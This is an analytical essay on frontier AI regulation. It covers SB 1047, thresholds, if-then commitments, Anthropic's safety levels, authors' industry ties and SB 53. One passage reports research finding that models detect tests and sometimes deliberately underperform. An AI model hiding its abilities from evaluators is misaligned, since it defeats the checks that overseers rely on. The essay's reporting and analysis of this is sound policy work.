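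Support for this kind of rule now extends well beyond critics of the 2024 statement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which summarizes where AI researchers from around the world agree, concludes that policymakers could greatly help research by establishing more transparency and reporting from frontier developers. The seventeen academics also favored transparency requirements, so they disagree with Casper and colleagues less about the rules than about how urgently governments should adopt them.

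#### Which parts of SB 1047 were highly committal?

We can use this distinction to sort the provisions of the bill that started the argument. The last column is our judgment, and we count a provision as highly committal if it binds strongly or would be hard to reverse.

| Duty on the developer | Kind of regulation | Highly committal? |
|---|---|---|
| Write a safety protocol and publish a redacted copy | Process | No |
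| Test before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests | Process | No |
| Hire an independent auditor and sign a statement of compliance every year | Process | No, though it costs money |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | Process | No |
| Leave whistleblowers unpunished | Process | No |
| Protect models against theft and misuse | Mostly process | Probably not |
| Be able to shut down every copy under its control | Mixed | Possibly |
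| Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Mixed | Possibly, depending on the courts |
| Do not use or release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Substantive | Yes |

Most of the bill was process regulation. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version described its requirements as "not onerous", partly because developers claimed to carry out similar assessments already. In *Guide to SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considered it by far the best "light-touch" bill anyone was going to get.

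Both descriptions fit most of the table but not the last row. The ban was also broader than its critics usually mentioned. In AGORA's archived copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the ban applied to a developer's own use of a model as well as to its release. The developer could still train and test a model with an unreasonable risk, but could not otherwise use it inside the company.

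One could defend even the ban on the academics' own terms. It applied only to models that posed an unreasonable risk, so the legislature did not have to prove in advance that any model was dangerous. But the bill did not specify what evidence would show an unreasonable risk. A developer with unclear test results would have had to guess how a court might see them, and a cautious one might have held back a harmless model. This objection resembles Lofgren's complaint that no standardized test existed, and it is much stronger against the ban than against the other eight rows.

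A legislature that took the statement literally could have passed those eight provisions and left out the ninth, the only one that could directly stop a release. It would still have gained test records, audits and incident reports that it could later use to judge whether it needed a ban.

### Are computing-power thresholds good enough?

Even a reporting rule has to specify who must report. SB 1047 and the Biden administration's executive order both used a threshold of 10^26 training operations, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25. The seventeen academics objected that nobody had solid evidence for these numbers.

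Casper and colleagues agree that computing power and cost can be poor guides to risk, a point they take from Sara Hooker and from Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler. A small model trained on data about viruses may be more dangerous than a much larger one that writes advertisements. But developers can estimate computing power before training starts, whereas they can test what a model does only once it exists. A high threshold also exempts universities and small companies. Casper and colleagues argue that there may be no other workable measure until governments have agencies that can test models well.

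Thresholds based on the computing power used in training have become harder to defend since 2024. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers now improve models by letting them use more computing power while they answer a question, which these thresholds do not count. Better methods also reduce the computing power needed to train a model with a given ability. If the amount needed for some dangerous ability halved every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 0.5 × 10^26 in three years, and a law with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would no longer cover it.

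Wiener's bill dealt with part of this problem. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the threshold for the number of operations, but the minimum cost of $100 million would have stayed, apart from adjustments for inflation. The law would therefore not have covered a cheap but dangerous model, whatever the agency did. SB 53, a later California bill, adds a test of company size. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the full duties apply only to developers that pass a computing power threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. This limits the burden to companies that can afford it, but small companies can also build dangerous models.

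How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires when a model crosses the threshold. A threshold that is too low causes some unnecessary paperwork if the developer only has to register the model, but deprives society of a useful product if the law forbids release. Casper and colleagues therefore accept rough thresholds for process regulation, such as registration, but want careful cost-benefit analysis for substantive rules, such as release bans.

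They overstate slightly when they call the cost of unnecessary registration "practically negligible" compared with the large risks of AI. In the terms used above, they compare C with L but should compare it with epL, the part of the expected loss that registration would prevent. Registration is cheap enough that they are probably still right.

The academics suggested a registry of capable models, but they also wanted more rigorous studies before anyone settled which models a law should cover. From its first day, a registry needs a criterion for which models to include, and the data it collected would make those studies much easier. It therefore seems better to start with an imperfect threshold and give someone the power to change it.

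### If-then commitments

Governments and companies can also use if-then commitments to decide now what they will do if a model shows a dangerous ability. Transformer's 2024 essay on evidence-based policy credits the idea to several people and groups, including the evaluation organization METR, the researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

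In Karnofsky's example, a model could replace an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. A developer that finds its model can do this may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it. The developer must also protect the weights well enough that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them.

The commitment is attractive because people with opposite expectations can both accept it. Someone who thinks the ability will never appear expects to pay for little more than the tests, while someone who expects it next year gets a response that is ready in time. If there is a 10 percent chance that a model will trigger a $10 billion response, the expected cost of that response is only $1 billion. Transformer calls this approach evidence-based because no restriction begins until a test has given a reason for it.

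The blueprint proposed by Bommasani and colleagues rests on the same reasoning, but it would be broader, because harm that has already happened could also trigger a response. It would also be weaker, because it would only recommend "candidate" responses, while an if-then commitment is supposed to bind someone. Even if the blueprint listed the right conditions, governments and companies could still be free to do nothing when one was met.

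Transformer describes three ways to make the commitments binding. Companies could make them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write and follow their own, or governments could write them. It prefers the second, the approach SB 1047 took. It argues that companies under competitive pressure will ignore promises that nobody enforces, but that officials do not yet know enough to put specific triggers into law. This is a sensible compromise for now, although it lets companies decide what counts as dangerous.

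Most commitments are still voluntary. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and many include if-then commitments. The frameworks differ widely. Meta's forbids release at its "high" level of risk and stops development at "critical", while Microsoft's requires further review and safeguards at both levels. Few frameworks set a numerical limit on risk, as regulators of aviation and nuclear power do. Some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk over existing ones, so many small increases can add up to a large one (the baseline problem).

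### Anthropic's triggers for biological weapons

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses such a trigger. Version 2.2, from 2025, placed models with early signs of dangerous abilities at AI Safety Level 2, and those that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse at level 3. Roughly, if a model could meaningfully help novices make and use biological or similar weapons, Anthropic would add stronger security, controls on use and real-time monitoring.

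In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the level 3 safeguards as a precaution. The company had not established that the model crossed the threshold, but it could not rule this out. Other developers made similar decisions that year.

By 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds, a lower one for help with known types of chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with new types. In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a more capable model, had not crossed the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agreed, but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

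#### What if the tests are unclear?

The trial by Hong and colleagues was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit from AI, and a company's response to such a result would depend on where it places the burden of proof. A company that requires proof of danger before acting would do nothing, while one that acts unless it can rule the danger out would add safeguards.

Anthropic took the second course in 2025, which is nearly the opposite of applying a high evidentiary standard. This was reasonable because the response was fairly light. The company could still sell the model, and it could relax the safeguards if later tests were reassuring. At the higher threshold, the necessary safeguards would probably cost more, and a company would be more tempted to treat an unclear result as a pass.

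Better tests would reduce the ambiguity, but models have become harder to test. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and that in some experiments models performed below their ability. A developer such as Anthropic could therefore run every test it promised and still miss the ability it was looking for.

#### Who judges, and who may move the line?

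Anthropic wrote the thresholds, ran the tests and interpreted the results. Other developers do much the same. Bengio and colleagues found no established way for outsiders to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable, and no standardized external audits of the safety frameworks. Anthropic may have judged its models correctly, and in 2025 it adopted safeguards that it could have found reasons to avoid. But a rival or regulator trying to confirm the November 2026 decision would have had to rely largely on what the company chose to publish.

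Companies also revise their thresholds. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had not yet defined the safety levels above 3, so the "then" half of its commitment was missing for the worst cases. The company probably could not have avoided revisions, since it wrote the first thresholds before anyone had built a model that came near them. A threshold that nobody could correct would have the same fault as a computing-power limit fixed in law.

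A company could loosen a threshold just as one of its models approaches it. Outsiders can more easily tell whether a change is a correction or an excuse if the developer explains it and also judges its current model by the old wording. SB 1047 would have partly addressed this problem by giving a developer that materially changed its safety protocol 30 days to publish the new version, with redactions, and send it to the attorney general. A company could still have lowered its standards, but it would have had to disclose the change.

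## Why did safety advocates suspect the statement of serving delay?

A company that wants to stop a safety law rarely says that it dislikes regulation, because asking for more research works better. According to Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*, the AI industry fought SB 1047 this way, with insiders making other arguments because they could not openly admit that they did not want regulation.

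Safety advocates had some reason to suspect the statement by Bommasani and colleagues of serving delay. Seventeen academics, several with stakes in AI companies, asked for strong evidence before strong laws just as a governor was deciding whether to sign one. Nobody can observe a catastrophe before it happens, and the academics never specified how much evidence would be enough. An opponent of almost any future law could therefore quote them and argue that the evidence still fell short. On this view, the statement would help cause delay whether or not its authors wanted that.

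Casper and colleagues came close to making this argument when they wrote that one of the main ways a powerful industry delays regulation is to assert that we need more evidence and consensus first. Transformer reported a "sudden uptick" in calls for evidence-based policy around the time of the veto, many of them from people who doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks.

### Timing and language

The legislature had finished with the bill by the end of August, so when the statement appeared on September 24, Newsom was the only person left to persuade. Academics who wanted to improve the bill would have done better to publish while legislators could still amend it. But the authors also had an innocent reason for the timing. They cited the fight over SB 1047, then at its height, as proof that experts lacked a shared evidence base. Publishing five days before the veto was also a poor way to bring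 it about. Politico's Jeremy White and Lara Korte, in *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024), called the veto one of Newsom's least surprising moves of the year. The authors must have known that people would read the statement as advice to Newsom, but we can infer little else from the date.

The similarity to the language of the bill's opponents is more striking. Zoe Lofgren signed three letters about SB 1047 within two weeks. On August 7, in the letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, she told Wiener that much of the bill lacked a sound evidentiary basis. On August 15 she and seven other California House Democrats complained to Newsom that methods for understanding AI's safety risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill was skewed toward "hypothetical existential risks", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s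 AI bill* (2024). On August 19 Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) told the speaker of the State Assembly that there was "simply a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. Five weeks later the academics asked for "a high evidentiary standard", and Newsom then wrote in his veto message that a California-only approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

Lofgren could not have taken her language from the statement, because she wrote first. The academics may have borrowed from her, or they may have shared some of her sources. Lofgren had cited the paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and others. She and Anna Eshoo, a fellow member of Congress, also cited a paper co-written by Sanmi Koyejo, another of the seventeen. Koyejo and his co-authors had argued that some abilities seem to emerge suddenly as models grow only because of how researchers score them. The two congresswomen used the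 paper to show how much AI safety researchers disagreed. The paper is odd evidence against a safety law, because steady progress would make dangerous abilities easier to foresee.

Lofgren and Eshoo wanted some regulation, not only delay. They supported the bill's whistleblower protections and welcomed its new public reporting requirements. They preferred federal rules on the physical tools used to make weapons. They also argued that developers would publish open models in another state and Californians would download them anyway. Better evidence of the danger would not answer this objection, because it is about whether the law would work. But the objection was weaker than it looked, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California. Lofgren and Eshoo still urged the legislature to reject the bill, including the parts they liked.

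Business groups made the same argument more crudely. In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade groups and policy organizations called the harms in the bill "entirely theoretical" because nobody had yet misused a foundation model to cause mass casualties. Taken literally, this means a state may legislate against mass killings only after one has happened. The groups also quoted research that concluded that language models pose no existential threat because they cannot acquire new skills by themselves. Even if that is true, it is irrelevant to the letter's own example of a person using a model to build a weapon.

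Wiener (2024) had already answered much of this in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. He pointed Lofgren to tests by national security experts and to warnings that OpenAI and Anthropic had published about their own models. He wrote that if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, the result would be "to never enact any legislation at all".

He also mentioned that several technology companies opposed both SB 1047 and some or all of the bills on deepfakes, misinformation and discrimination, although Lofgren had found ample evidence of such harms. KQED's *Newsom Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* reports that two other broad proposals, on labeling AI-generated content and on discrimination by hiring software, died in August after growing opposition from the technology industry and others. This opposition is the best reason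 to doubt the industry's sincerity, because a lack of evidence is probably not a company's real objection if it fights rules on proven harms as well as speculative ones.

This test counts against some companies but not against the academics. Two of them, Nelson and Venkatasubramanian, had worked on the White House's blueprint for protecting people from these proven harms. Newsom also does fairly well on the test, since he signed 17 other AI bills that month.

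### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Tobacco is the best-documented case of an industry delaying rules by asking for science. By 1950, studies in Britain and the United States had linked smoking to lung cancer. In January 1954, the main American cigarette companies bought advertisements in more than 400 newspapers, denying that anyone had proved the link and promising to pay for research. They funded the research, and for decades they cited the remaining questions as a reason to wait. In 1964, the US surgeon general concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Casper and colleagues recount that a year later a cancer doctor was still telling Congress to take no action without "reasonably positive evidence". Brown & Williamson, a subsidiary of British American Tobacco, described the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In 2006, a federal judge found that the companies had defrauded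 the public.

S. J. Green, British American Tobacco's head of research in the 1960s and 1970s, helped run its part of this campaign. After breaking with the company, he wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He thought governments should do what is reasonable in the circumstances. "Always" is too strong, and the seventeen academics did not ask for proof, but Green had seen from inside the industry how effective such a demand can be.

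Oil companies' own scientists warned them about climate change, but the companies later cast doubt on it. In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer, who opposed strong climate policy, called the science "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time". His sentence would be fairly close to the 2024 statement if "highly committal policy" replaced "drastic action".

Casper and colleagues turned this similarity into a quiz. They printed the doctor's words, Singer's and a passage from the August 15 letter to Newsom with the subjects blacked out, and invited readers to guess which was about AI. The quiz is effective but proves less than it seems to, because honest and dishonest doubters use the same words. Blacking out the subject also makes a fairly specific claim look like a general plea for delay. In the very similar passage that Lofgren had sent to Wiener a week earlier, she was writing about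 open models, and she cited a federal report that advised against restricting them for now but recommended watching for risks.

The analogy fails in several ways. The cigarette companies disputed large studies of actual smokers. In 2024 nobody had comparable evidence about AI catastrophes, and the models that SB 1047 covered did not exist. The cigarette companies also publicly denied what their own researchers privately believed. No known document shows any of the seventeen academics privately accepting the evidence for catastrophic risk while publicly calling it weak.

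AI companies also differ from tobacco companies in what they tell the public. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both signed the 2023 statement that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, mostly accepts the tobacco parallel but concedes this difference. She mentions a cynical explanation, that executives stress the danger so that governments will turn to them for guidance. Perhaps some do, but if denial is treated as a tobacco tactic and warnings as a subtler one, companies have no way to appear honest.

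Cigarette companies paid for plenty of research, so calling for it does not distinguish the academics from them. The most useful difference is in their approach to secrecy. The companies' strategy depended on hiding their own findings, and a law forcing them to publish those findings in 1954 would have ruined it. Bommasani and colleagues favored transparency requirements for AI developers, which someone trying to protect the industry by prolonging doubt would be unlikely to recommend.

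### The authors' company ties

Casper and colleagues' most specific complaint was that five of the seventeen authors had for-profit affiliations that the statement did not disclose. The original text listed only the authors' universities and research institutes. The table shows the five authors and the companies involved; the last column is our judgment.

| Author | Company and role | How much SB 1047 might have affected it |
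|---|---|---|
| Joelle Pineau | Vice president of AI research at Meta | Directly. Meta trains large open models and opposed the bill. |
| Percy Liang | Cofounder of Together AI | Possibly. It rents out computing power, and the bill also put duties on companies that supply computing power for training. |
| Ion Stoica | Cofounder of Databricks and Anyscale | Indirectly. Both sell tools to companies that build AI. |
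| Fei-Fei Li | Cofounder of World Labs | Probably not at first, because few start-ups could afford a $100 million training run. |
| Gaël Varoquaux | Cofounder of :probabl | Hardly at all. It supports open-source software for machine learning. |

In October 2024 the authors added a disclaimer: "Several authors have unlisted affiliations in addition to their listed university affiliation." They also wrote that the piece reflected only their personal views. But they did not say which authors had unlisted affiliations or name the companies, so readers could not tell what the possible conflicts of interest were. Casper and colleagues kept the complaint in the April 2025 version of their paper, calling it a "red flag" that a demand for more evidence came partly from people with "conveniently hidden industry ties".

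The complaint about the document is correct, though "hidden" is a little strong, since anyone could have found Pineau's job or Stoica's companies with a quick search. But a busy legislator would not have searched. The statement gave no data to show that strong laws need strong evidence, and relied heavily on readers trusting the judgment and standing of seventeen academics who looked independent. Readers therefore needed to know who paid these academics.

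The ties themselves are weaker evidence of motive. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities, which found that 88 percent of AI faculty, and 97 percent of those who worked on ethics, had at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. If nearly everyone in the field has such a tie, it cannot explain why some supported SB 1047 and others did not. However, a current job at Meta is a much stronger interest than an old research grant, and Pineau's job there was the tie that most deserved mention in the statement.

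The authors did much better in July 2025, when all seventeen published an article in *Science* with three new colleagues. The acknowledgments name Li's position at World Labs, Stoica's at Databricks and Anyscale, and Liang's at Together AI and three other companies. They list no company for Varoquaux, or for Pineau, who had left Meta that spring. They also reveal ties that Casper and colleagues had not counted:

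- Sanjeev Arora worked part-time at Meta.
- Yejin Choi was a consultant to NVIDIA, which makes most of the chips used to train AI.
- Sanmi Koyejo was a cofounder of Virtue AI.
- Dawn Song, one of the statement's two lead authors, was also at Virtue AI and had founded another company, Oasis Labs.

The acknowledgments do not give starting dates, so we cannot tell which of these ties already existed in September 2024. Not every company would gain from weaker rules, either. Virtue AI sells tools for testing and securing AI systems, so a law requiring such tests would bring it customers.

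Disclosure probably improved in part because *Science* requires authors to declare competing interests, whereas the seventeen academics published the 2024 statement themselves, with no editor to ask for a declaration. That doesn't excuse the omission from the statement, because they follow disclosure rules in their ordinary work.

### Li and the governor's study

Newsom added to the suspicion on the day of the veto by choosing Li to help lead the study that would guide his next steps. Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, said in the California Governor's Office announcement that to govern AI effectively "we need to depend upon scientific evidence". Her company had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024), and its investors included Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against the bill.

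Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California, one of the bill's sponsors, told Politico that it was "ironic" to put outspoken opponents of the bill in charge of devising safety guardrails. She doubted that anything meaningful would come of it. Economic Security California Action's press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), described the veto as the loss of the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

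Li replied that it would be ironic to write safeguards without the experts who build AI, including those from universities and start-ups. She added that if her position was a conflict of interest, so was that of the leaders of large technology companies, who had long had the most say. Her point about expertise is fair, but it doesn't answer Olle, who had objected to her stance on the bill. Nor do other people's larger conflicts of interest remove her own.

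Zvi Mowshowitz was more scathing. He did not believe Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 ignored smaller models, because a few weeks earlier the governor had worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on the industry. From Li's role and Newsom's plan to regulate particular uses of AI, he concluded that Andreessen Horowitz had eventually swayed the governor. He gave no direct evidence. The firm's investment in World Labs shows a shared interest, but not that the firm chose Li or told her what to think. Newsom also had a simpler reason to pick her, because he had worked with her institute since 2023.

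In *Californians want controls on AI*, published in The Guardian, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2024) criticized Governor Newsom and the industry. He reported that years of polls had found both Republicans and Democrats worried about AI, favored regulation and did not trust companies to police themselves. He thought Newsom had vetoed a popular bill mainly because the industry resisted it. The polls make it harder to claim that the public wanted to wait, though they cannot settle whether the bill was well designed.

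Olle's skepticism was reasonable in October 2024, but the study turned out better than she feared. In its final report, the group Li led with Chayes and Cuéllar counted predictions and simulations as evidence, which is more favorable to advocates of early action than anything in the academics' statement.

### Transformer's test

Transformer argued that anyone calling for evidence-based policy should name concrete triggers for action. We can judge them by whether they do so, without guessing at their motives.

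The groups behind the NetChoice letter do worst by this test. The only evidence they mentioned was a mass casualty event, and a law passed only after such an event would come too late for its victims. Lofgren asked for better tests and a sound evidentiary basis but did not say what test result would change her mind. Neither did Newsom, though he commissioned a study and promised to work on legislation in the next session. Casado wanted to understand AI's marginal risks first but did not say how large a risk would be enough.

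The seventeen academics fall in between, because they named no triggers but proposed a blueprint that would contain them. Transformer therefore treated the statement as part of the solution, and was suspicious only of people who used the slogan and refused to be specific. That was generous in October 2024, when the proposal was new, and it became harder to justify as time passed and no blueprint appeared.

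The test doesn't prove good or bad faith. Transformer itself thought that officials knew too little to write particular triggers into law, and an honest academic might leave them out for the same reason. Someone who wants no regulation can always name a trigger that will never occur. The test works best when the trigger is something researchers could observe before anyone is hurt, such as a model that reliably helps novices with the hardest steps of making a weapon.

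Supporters of SB 1047 should face a similar question. The bill left it to developers to specify when they would shut down a model, and it did not define an "unreasonable" risk. Few supporters said what test results would convince them the law was unnecessary.

### What the authors wanted and how others used their work

Nobody has published emails, drafts or minutes that show why the authors wrote the statement, so the only evidence of their intentions is what they did in public, which varied. Li wanted SB 1047 to fail. Song is much harder to describe as an opponent of safety rules. In 2024 she wrote an article on managing extreme AI risks with Bengio, Hinton, David Krueger and others. Krueger later wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* with two co-authors. Song also sat on the planning committee of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that includes the risk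 of losing control of AI. Narayanan doubts that anyone can estimate such risks and had said so before SB 1047 reached Newsom. Seventeen people with such different records probably did not share a hidden purpose, although some of them may have welcomed the veto.

Casper and colleagues similarly warned against taking a "one-dimensional view" of people who call for evidence-based policy, or drawing conclusions from quotes out of context. They described these people as a diverse group who do not always agree. They also thanked Song and Bommasani for discussing the subject with them. Their main worry was that others could misuse arguments like the statement's, which could happen even if the people who wrote it did not want delay.

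The text contains evidence for both sides. Its one-sided warning about hasty legislation favors delay, but its call for an early warning system does not. Read literally, it was also not an argument against most of SB 1047, because its condition covered only highly committal policy. The authors could have made this clear in one sentence by saying which parts of the bill they would accept. Leaving that out probably invited more suspicion than anything else in the text.

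How others used the academics' work is easier to document. Lofgren used the February 2024 paper by Kapoor, Bommasani and others against SB 1047, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce then cited her letter in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*. Within six months, a finding that researchers had not measured a risk well had become part of the case against the bill. The researchers need not have intended this, and it happened before they published the statement.

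Casado made the clearest use of the statement against new rules when he invoked its authors in December 2024, more than two months after the veto. There is no sign that Newsom or Lofgren used it. The suspicion therefore fits the statement's later use better than its role in the defeat of SB 1047.

People can also demand more evidence about harms that others consider proven. Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford center on geopolitics and technology, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Lofgren had cited discrimination as an example of a risk with ample evidence. Without an agreed standard of evidence, opponents of almost any rule can make Helberg's argument.

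In their 2025 article, the seventeen authors accepted the historical part of the criticism. They wrote that people had at times "co-opted" evidence-based policy to justify inaction, gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples, and cited Casper and colleagues in the same passage. They also wrote that policymakers should not remain idle while the evidence is weak, and proposed ways for governments to produce more evidence.

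## Which evidence-producing policies did the authors propose in 2025, and which became law?

On July 31, 2025, the seventeen academics published a second policy article, in *Science*, with three new co-authors: Jennifer Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Scott Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment. All three had worked on the study that Governor Newsom commissioned after the veto. The group made six recommendations, most meant to produce evidence about AI. Two months later, California enacted parts of three recommendations in SB 53, and New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

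### What changed after 2024

In the *Science* article, the authors argued that governments should use policy to speed up the production of evidence. In Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), Bommasani explained that they wanted to avoid being "paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The *Science* article does not include "highly committal policy" or "a high evidentiary standard", the phrase that had caused the most trouble in 2024.

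Under the 2024 statement, having little evidence about a risk was a reason for legislators to hold back from strong laws. Under the 2025 article, it is also a reason to pass laws that make developers test, disclose and report. Casper and colleagues had argued much the same a few months earlier, and the *Science* article cited them on the misuse of evidence-based policy. Bommasani said in the interview that people had also used partial evidence to make the science look less certain than it was.

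However, the authors did not retract their earlier high standard of evidence. None of their six recommendations would ban a developer from releasing a model, so a legislator considering such a ban still cannot tell how much evidence they would want. They may have changed their minds about the standard, or they may have been writing about a different question.

They also kept marginal risk as a way to identify new dangers and decide how to intervene. Their baseline was existing technologies such as internet search engines. A regulator who compared every new model with search engines, rather than with the previous model, would notice if many small increases in risk added up.

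The authors' 2024 statement listed nine risks without ranking them. Their 2025 article followed the *International AI Safety Report* in separating harms that were already happening, such as scams, sexual images made without consent, bias and privacy violations, from risks with only partial evidence, such as large-scale job losses, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. The authors saw expert disagreement about this second group as a reason for governments to gather evidence faster.

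### "Trust but verify"

The group that Li, Chayes and Cuéllar led for Newsom published its final report six weeks before the *Science* article. Bommasani and Singer were the report's lead writers, and Ho, Liang and Song were senior advisers, which helps explain why the two texts have a lot in common.

Chayes and colleagues called their approach "trust but verify". Governments would rely on AI companies to design their own safety practices, because the companies know the technology best, but the companies would have to disclose enough for others to check their claims. The group recommended public reporting, outside evaluations, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harm after release.

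Chayes and colleagues defended their position with historical examples. They cited the records of tobacco and oil companies as evidence that outsiders need to check a company's claims. They also cited the early internet, whose designers planned for isolated systems. The resulting security problems persisted long after people had recognized them, because everyone had built on the original design. Chayes and colleagues concluded that early choices matter, which is an argument against waiting too long.

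The group did not claim that AI companies had the same motives as tobacco or oil companies, and it described rules on pesticides, buildings and seat belts that had worked well. But nearly all its examples support the case for some regulation. The report would have been more persuasive if it had discussed at length an industry where early rules arguably did more harm than good.

It argues that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do enormous harm. That is true, but this prediction, like the forecast of damage to the ozone layer, rests on well-tested science. Predictions about the loss of control over AI still lack that basis.

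Chayes and colleagues did not endorse any bill, but the legislature adopted several of their principles almost word for word in the findings at the start of SB 53 (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025).

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presented SB 53 as a way to build public trust without slowing innovation. The law took effect in January 2026. Its full duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million.

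According to California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), such a developer must:

- publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it;
- publish a report with each new model that describes its risk assessments, whether the model reached any of the company's risk thresholds and whether outsiders helped with the assessments;
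- report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat;
- refrain from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger, and give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

Every three months, the developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. A catastrophic risk is one that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

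The state sets no standard for the frameworks. A California State Assembly analysis noted that developers only have to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. A company can therefore comply by writing a weak framework and following it, though it may not publish a strong one and then ignore it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

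#### What the legislature removed

The bill lost some of its best sources of evidence shortly before it passed. The legislature's analysis lists these among the recent amendments:

- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030, disappeared.
- Some kinds of incident became reportable only if they actually caused harm.
- Contractors lost their protection as whistleblowers.
- Risk assessments of models for internal use no longer had to be public.
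- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million.

The change to incident reports was particularly important. After the California report came out, a California Senate press release from Wiener had listed major cyberattacks and loss of control over a model as examples of incidents companies would have to report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticized the late changes that narrowed who counts as a whistleblower. Contractors often do safety testing, so they may be the first to see a problem.

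Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, although Chayes and colleagues had warned against thresholds based on a company's size. They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built a highly capable model with relatively few resources. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this warning in a letter opposing the bill. The groups interpreted the report correctly, but they also used the letter to object to the fines and ask for at least 60 days to correct violations without a penalty.

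Anthropic supported SB 53. It told legislators that the bill would formalize what the company and other leading developers already did, and that without such a law, competition might push companies to cut back on safety and disclosure.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It also applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires them to publish frameworks, but it gives them only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the state has opened registration for these developers. Of the three states, New York has come closest to the registry the academics suggested in 2024, though they wanted to register models rather than developers.

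Illinois went further on verification with SB 315, signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028.

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank, compares the three laws and calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Even some people who are usually wary of regulation now accept this part of the academics' program.

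### What became of the six recommendations?

1. **Encourage testing before release.** Tests can show what a model is able to do while its developer can still change its plans. The authors cited press reports that competition was shortening these tests. They also wanted outside testers to disclose their working conditions, including who paid them, how much access they had and whether they could publish unfavorable results. SB 53 makes developers describe their assessments but requires no particular test. The European Union's AI Act does require evaluations of the most powerful models, though researchers have not agreed on which ones are good enough.

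2. **Require developers to share more information.** In a 2024 index of 14 AI companies, most scored poorly on explaining how they reduce risk. The authors wanted companies to inform the public as well as governments, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a harm. The published frameworks in all three states partly achieve this. But CalMatters (2025) reported that nobody can obtain SB 53's incident reports through a public records request. The governor and legislators can see them, possibly with redactions.

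3. **Monitor what happens after release.** A database of incidents can reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. The authors pointed out that nobody had settled who should report, what counts as an incident and who needs to know. SB 53 answers all three questions, but its definition of an incident is very narrow. It also does not require data on ordinary use, which companies disclosed less about than anything else in the index. Without that data, researchers cannot tell whether more incidents mean that AI has become more dangerous or just more popular.

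4. **Protect outside researchers.** To find out how easily a criminal could misuse a model, researchers often have to get around its safeguards. This usually breaks the developer's terms of service, so they risk losing their accounts or being sued. The authors recommended a safe harbor, meaning legal protection for people who test AI systems in good faith, follow agreed rules and report what they find responsibly. About 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in 2024, and Chayes and colleagues recommended one too. SB 53 does not include it. This is a surprising omission, since a safe harbor would cost the state very little.

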